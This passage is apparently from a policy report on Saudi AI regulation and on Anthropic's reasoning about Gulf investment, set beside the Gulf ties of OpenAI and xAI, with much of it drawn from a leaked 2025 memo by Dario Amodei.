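The point about conditions is good, but the threat that Gulf buyers will turn to China is less convincing, at least for now. Amodei, who opposes selling advanced chips to China, says it is several years behind the US in producing them in quantity. If he is right, Gulf buyers have no equal alternative, and the US could ask more of them than it does.

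Conditions also become harder to enforce after delivery, because the department can refuse further shipments but cannot easily recall chips that have already arrived. Rules written to keep chips away from China would do little to protect a Saudi dissident whose own government used the chips for surveillance.

### Saudi rules on powerful models

The rights group ADHRB called the Saudi AI market unregulated, which is nearly true of powerful models. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the kingdom has no law specific to AI. Saudi data protection law and cybersecurity controls are binding and apply to AI systems, but they cover personal data and network security. They don't address whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether its developer can control it.

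Most of the newer documents come from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of AI policy.

| Document | Status | Testing, incidents and shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Principles (2023) | Published, not binding | Companies assess themselves; the principles rule out systems with "unacceptable" risks |
| Global AI Hub Law (2025) | Draft | No rules for AI models; it settles whose law applies to hosted data |
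| National AI Risk Management Framework (2026) | Published, not binding | Companies run their own incident procedures and decide whether to stop a system; no testing standards |
| Responsible AI Policy (2026) | Draft, intended to be binding | Safety tests before release of high-risk systems, incident reports, suspension orders |

Parts of the ethics principles sound strict, but GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* notes that the organisations adopting them are primarily responsible for their own compliance.

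The risk framework is more detailed and covers large language models. Companies rate the likelihood and impact of each harm on four levels, then multiply the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 16. This works badly for rare disasters, because a catastrophic harm with a yearly chance below 1% would score 4, which counts as "medium". In the framework's own worked example, a government office uses a language model to draft internal reports under human review, and all eight risks are also rated medium, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. A company could therefore follow the method carefully and still give a small chance of mass casualties the same rating as the risks of drafting an internal report.

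The draft Responsible AI Policy is the most serious attempt at safety governance. It would ban the release of "critical-risk" systems. Developers could not release a high-risk system until SDAIA had accredited their safety reports and test results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). SDAIA could also order a system suspended. The rules would apply to government bodies as well as companies, starting with large companies and high-risk sectors. Their effect on the most capable models would depend on the risk tier SDAIA assigns to those models.

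Sources disagree on whether the policy is already in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) listed it in July among the policies regulators had issued. The September entry in the OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) describes it as binding but still "proposed or under development", so it was probably still a draft then.

Even a final version would leave a problem of independence. SDAIA is part of a government headed by the crown prince, who also chairs Humain, so an official who wanted to suspend one of Humain's models would be acting against his own prime minister's company.

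American developers that move chips to Saudi Arabia should still have to follow some state safety laws, because these laws apply to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amodei notes that neither law applies to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

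As written, the Saudi draft goes further than these American laws because it would require official approval before a high-risk release. But the American laws would do little to regulate Humain, because they place no general duty on a company that only hosts another developer's chips and probably would not apply to a Saudi developer that offered its models only in Saudi Arabia. If Humain trained a powerful model for Saudi use today, apparently no binding rule would require it to test the model for dangerous abilities first.

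## AI companies and Gulf money: the Anthropic memo and what followed

Anthropic refused Saudi money more than a year before Humain existed, and later accepted money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the later decision in a leaked message to staff. The message shows how one AI company reasoned about Gulf money in private, and outsiders can compare it with what Anthropic has done since. It is much weaker evidence about Saudi Arabia than about Qatar or Abu Dhabi.

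### Saudi buyers ruled out in 2024

In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic to repay FTX's customers. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, and one of CNBC's anonymous sources said executives had cited national security. According to the story, which Newsio reposted as *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor*, the founders could challenge any buyer but did not plan to challenge other sovereign funds, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

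A company tied to Mubadala then bought nearly $500 million of the shares. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought another $50 million, which he now values at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. FTX's estate was the seller, so none of this money went to Anthropic.

Later accounts sometimes make the exclusion broader than it was. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic ruled out money from the whole region on national security and moral grounds. CNBC described only a Saudi exclusion, and its source mentioned only national security. Its reporters mentioned Khashoggi's killing and the kingdom's warmer relations with China as background, but did not say that either was the reason for the exclusion.

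The FTX shares also carried no voting rights, so Anthropic's executives seem to have considered Saudi ownership a security problem even when the owner would have no formal say in the company. They have not publicly explained why Emirati ownership of the same shares was acceptable.

### The message of July 2025

Amodei sent the message over Slack on 20 July 2025, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). WIRED obtained it and published much of its argument. Anthropic planned to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, but did not say whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed.

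Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and thought that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He still opposed large data centres in the region, but thought investment was acceptable if it was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" and gave the investor no leverage. He also supported selling Anthropic's services there.

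Much of the message was about competitors. Anthropic had pushed unsuccessfully for a rule against large Gulf data centres because it expected companies to get "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East" without one. In May 2025 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accompanied President Trump on his tour of the region. Anthropic was absent, as Kurko (2025) noted in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Amodei concluded that Anthropic had to recover some of the lost ground "while remaining less objectionable".

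Amodei acknowledged that the money would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle to run a business on. He also expected investors to gain "some soft power", because a company hoping for their money in the next funding round would find it harder to refuse their requests. He planned to accept only money offered without conditions, though he worried that the largest sums would come with them.

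### How well the argument holds up

Amodei anticipated the charge of hypocrisy. He argued that a company doesn't contradict itself if it asks for a ban on something and then, if the ban fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly does it too. This seems right as a general principle. An airline can support a tax on jet fuel and keep flying before one passes, since grounding its planes would ruin it and barely affect total emissions.

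However, the principle fits Anthropic's case only loosely. The ban Anthropic had wanted was on large data centres, not on the kind of investment it decided to accept. Its rivals' data centres gave them an advantage, and Amodei wanted Gulf money to make up for part of it, but this did not compel Anthropic to take Gulf shareholders.

The argument mostly depends on passive investment being much less dangerous than a data centre, and it probably is. A shareholder cannot seize chips, cut off their electricity or copy model weights from them. The remaining harms are the ones Amodei named. Rulers get richer, and the company may become reluctant to offend them.

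Critics also quote Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he wanted democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". One answer is that Gulf money could serve that goal if it keeps an American company at the frontier. This answer would be more convincing if Anthropic had needed the money to stay there.

The "less objectionable" standard is the weakest part of the reasoning because it compares Anthropic with its rivals. If OpenAI trains its largest models in Abu Dhabi, Anthropic could train smaller ones there and still meet the standard. The same logic could excuse one concession after another. Anthropic has not taken it that far because Amodei separately judges Gulf data centres too dangerous, but he could change his mind under pressure.

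### Qatar and Abu Dhabi invest

Qatar invested first. In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). A month later Amodei met executives of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm founded by Mubadala and G42, during a Middle East tour, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025).

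In February 2026 MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round. Days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was the final amount, MGX supplied a few percent of the round at most. QIA also took part, and both funds invested again in the $65 billion round of May 2026. Zawya reported QIA's investment in that round, and GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that co-led it, reported MGX's.

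It is unclear when MGX first became a shareholder. EnterpriseAM called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, but Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX already held a stake by then. That stake may have come from the FTX sale, given Mubadala's role in both, but nobody seems to have confirmed it.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and MGX bought more shares in the offering. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake showed a paper gain of about $20 billion at that day's closing price. The gain is more than seven times the cash that Aramco is putting into Humain this year, and it bears out Amodei's warning about who would get richer.

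It is harder to say whether Anthropic needed these investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the company's stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, and it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. The total Gulf contribution is not public, but judging by MGX's February investment, Anthropic could have turned these funds away and still had nearly all of its cash.

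Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, before the three big rounds. The case for needing Gulf money was reasonable then, but it was much weaker by May 2026 and weaker still in November, when investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

The main counterargument is that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times the cash it holds. Mowshowitz expects it to need even more. But Anthropic will presumably pay most of that over several years out of revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A few billion dollars from Qatar and Abu Dhabi would make little difference to the total.

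### What the investors might influence

MGX has very little formal power over Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a $20 billion gain equals about 1.1% of the company. MGX's whole stake is somewhat larger because it also includes what MGX paid. Mowshowitz explains that the founders hold a special share that lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Fortune reported in October 2026 that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most board members, which belongs to a separate trust.

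Voting control does not reduce the soft power that worried Amodei, which comes from the hope of more money. The listing should help, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public instead of depending on a few large funds.

Anthropic becoming quieter about the Gulf would be one sign of soft power, but the evidence that it did is mixed. In December 2025, three months after Qatar's first investment, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra was still pressing the US Senate for controls on advanced chips, but he directed his argument at the Chinese Communist Party (Chhabra 2025). A month later, Amodei's essay advised caution about very large data centres where the rule of law is weak, without naming a Gulf state.

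Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could automate repression. It discusses foreign data centres mainly as a way for Chinese companies to use American chips they cannot legally buy, and it does not discuss the Gulf states. Investors' influence could explain the omission, but so could the paper's stated reason for focusing on the Chinese Communist Party, that no other regime is as able to use the most advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

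### The Intercept's criticism

The fullest attack on Anthropic's position is The Intercept's June 2026 article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*. It accuses the company of a double standard for warning against authoritarian AI in its May paper while an authoritarian monarchy owns part of Anthropic. The article is about Abu Dhabi and makes no claim about Saudi investment. It also concedes that the Emirati stake is probably small and its influence limited, because MGX invested late.

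Its strongest material concerns MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser and also chairs G42. The New York Times had reported that the Emirati government used the messaging app ToTok for surveillance. In 2020 Bill Marczak, whose evidence later helped al-Masarir win his case against Saudi Arabia, linked Tahnoon to the app through G42. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. Anthropic therefore has an investor whose chairman runs a security service and has been linked to the kind of AI surveillance that Anthropic's own policy paper condemns.

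The Intercept also examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools, including its AI model, Claude. The records don't show what the staff use Claude for, though it is probably office work. This use may still matter more than the shares. In its paper, Anthropic worries about powerful authoritarian systems having "access to frontier AI systems", which customers get and shareholders do not. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept.

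Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction, though he agrees with the company about restricting chip exports to China. The leaked memo is some evidence against his view of the company's motives. Amodei was writing to his own staff, not to regulators, and he still treated Gulf data centres as dangerous. That fits better with the view that he believed in the danger and decided to accept a smaller version of it.

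Other critics have used the memo less carefully. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the human rights principles in Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how the model should behave. Those principles governed a chatbot's answers, so taking Qatari money did not break them, but the contrast is embarrassing for a company that advertises its ethics.

People who worry about Gulf data centres do not always object to Gulf shareholders. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that a Middle Eastern dictatorship might seize AI clusters, but his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, appears alongside MGX on GIC's list of significant investors in the May round. This suggests that MGX's presence did not put him off, though sharing a funding round is not an endorsement.

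### Saudi stakes and Gulf data centres

No Saudi state investment in Anthropic has come to light. Semafor's June 2026 comparison of Gulf holdings listed Humain only as a backer of xAI. GIC's list includes no Saudi fund, but it is incomplete, since it omits QIA. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, PIF or anyone else can buy its shares on the open market, so the company can refuse Saudi investors only in direct share sales.

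Anthropic does not seem to have made a deal for a Gulf data centre either. In August 2026 it announced new sites in the United States, which GIC and the Australian firm Macquarie will pay for and Anthropic will rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). It has kept to the memo on this point for more than sixteen months. The pressure to make such a deal will probably grow, because American companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad and both Saudi Arabia and the UAE want it (AGSI, *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*).

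Anthropic's nearest thing to a Saudi connection is indirect. It gets some of its computing from SpaceX, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and Humain owns SpaceX shares. Humain acquired them by investing $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). SpaceX was expected to list at $1.77 trillion. Even if Humain's stake had tripled in value by then, it would have been about half a percent of the company, so very little of what Anthropic pays SpaceX could benefit the Saudi state.

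OpenAI has gone further with Abu Dhabi than Anthropic has. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round after investing in the company several times. OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster on a campus G42 is developing, which may reach 5 GW. Hancock reported in June that the first 200 MW should start running before the end of 2026. Anthropic wanted the US government to prevent this kind of project.

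xAI has the closest ties to Saudi Arabia. Besides Humain, its Saudi backers include Kingdom Holding, the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, which joined a funding round in December 2024 along with QIA and Oman's state fund. MGX invested in the same round as Humain.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI (now part of SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi investors | None known | None known | Humain, Kingdom Holding |
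| Abu Dhabi's MGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar's QIA | Yes | Not listed by Semafor | Yes |
| Gulf data centre | None known | Under construction in Abu Dhabi | Planned in Saudi Arabia |

For critics of Saudi Arabia, xAI is therefore a better example than Anthropic, even though no similar memo has leaked from xAI. Humain has invested $3 billion in the company and would host its planned Saudi data centre. Nobody has shown that the investment depended on xAI agreeing to the data centre, but together the two deals look much like the exchange Amodei feared, in which taking a Gulf state's money makes it harder to refuse a data centre there.
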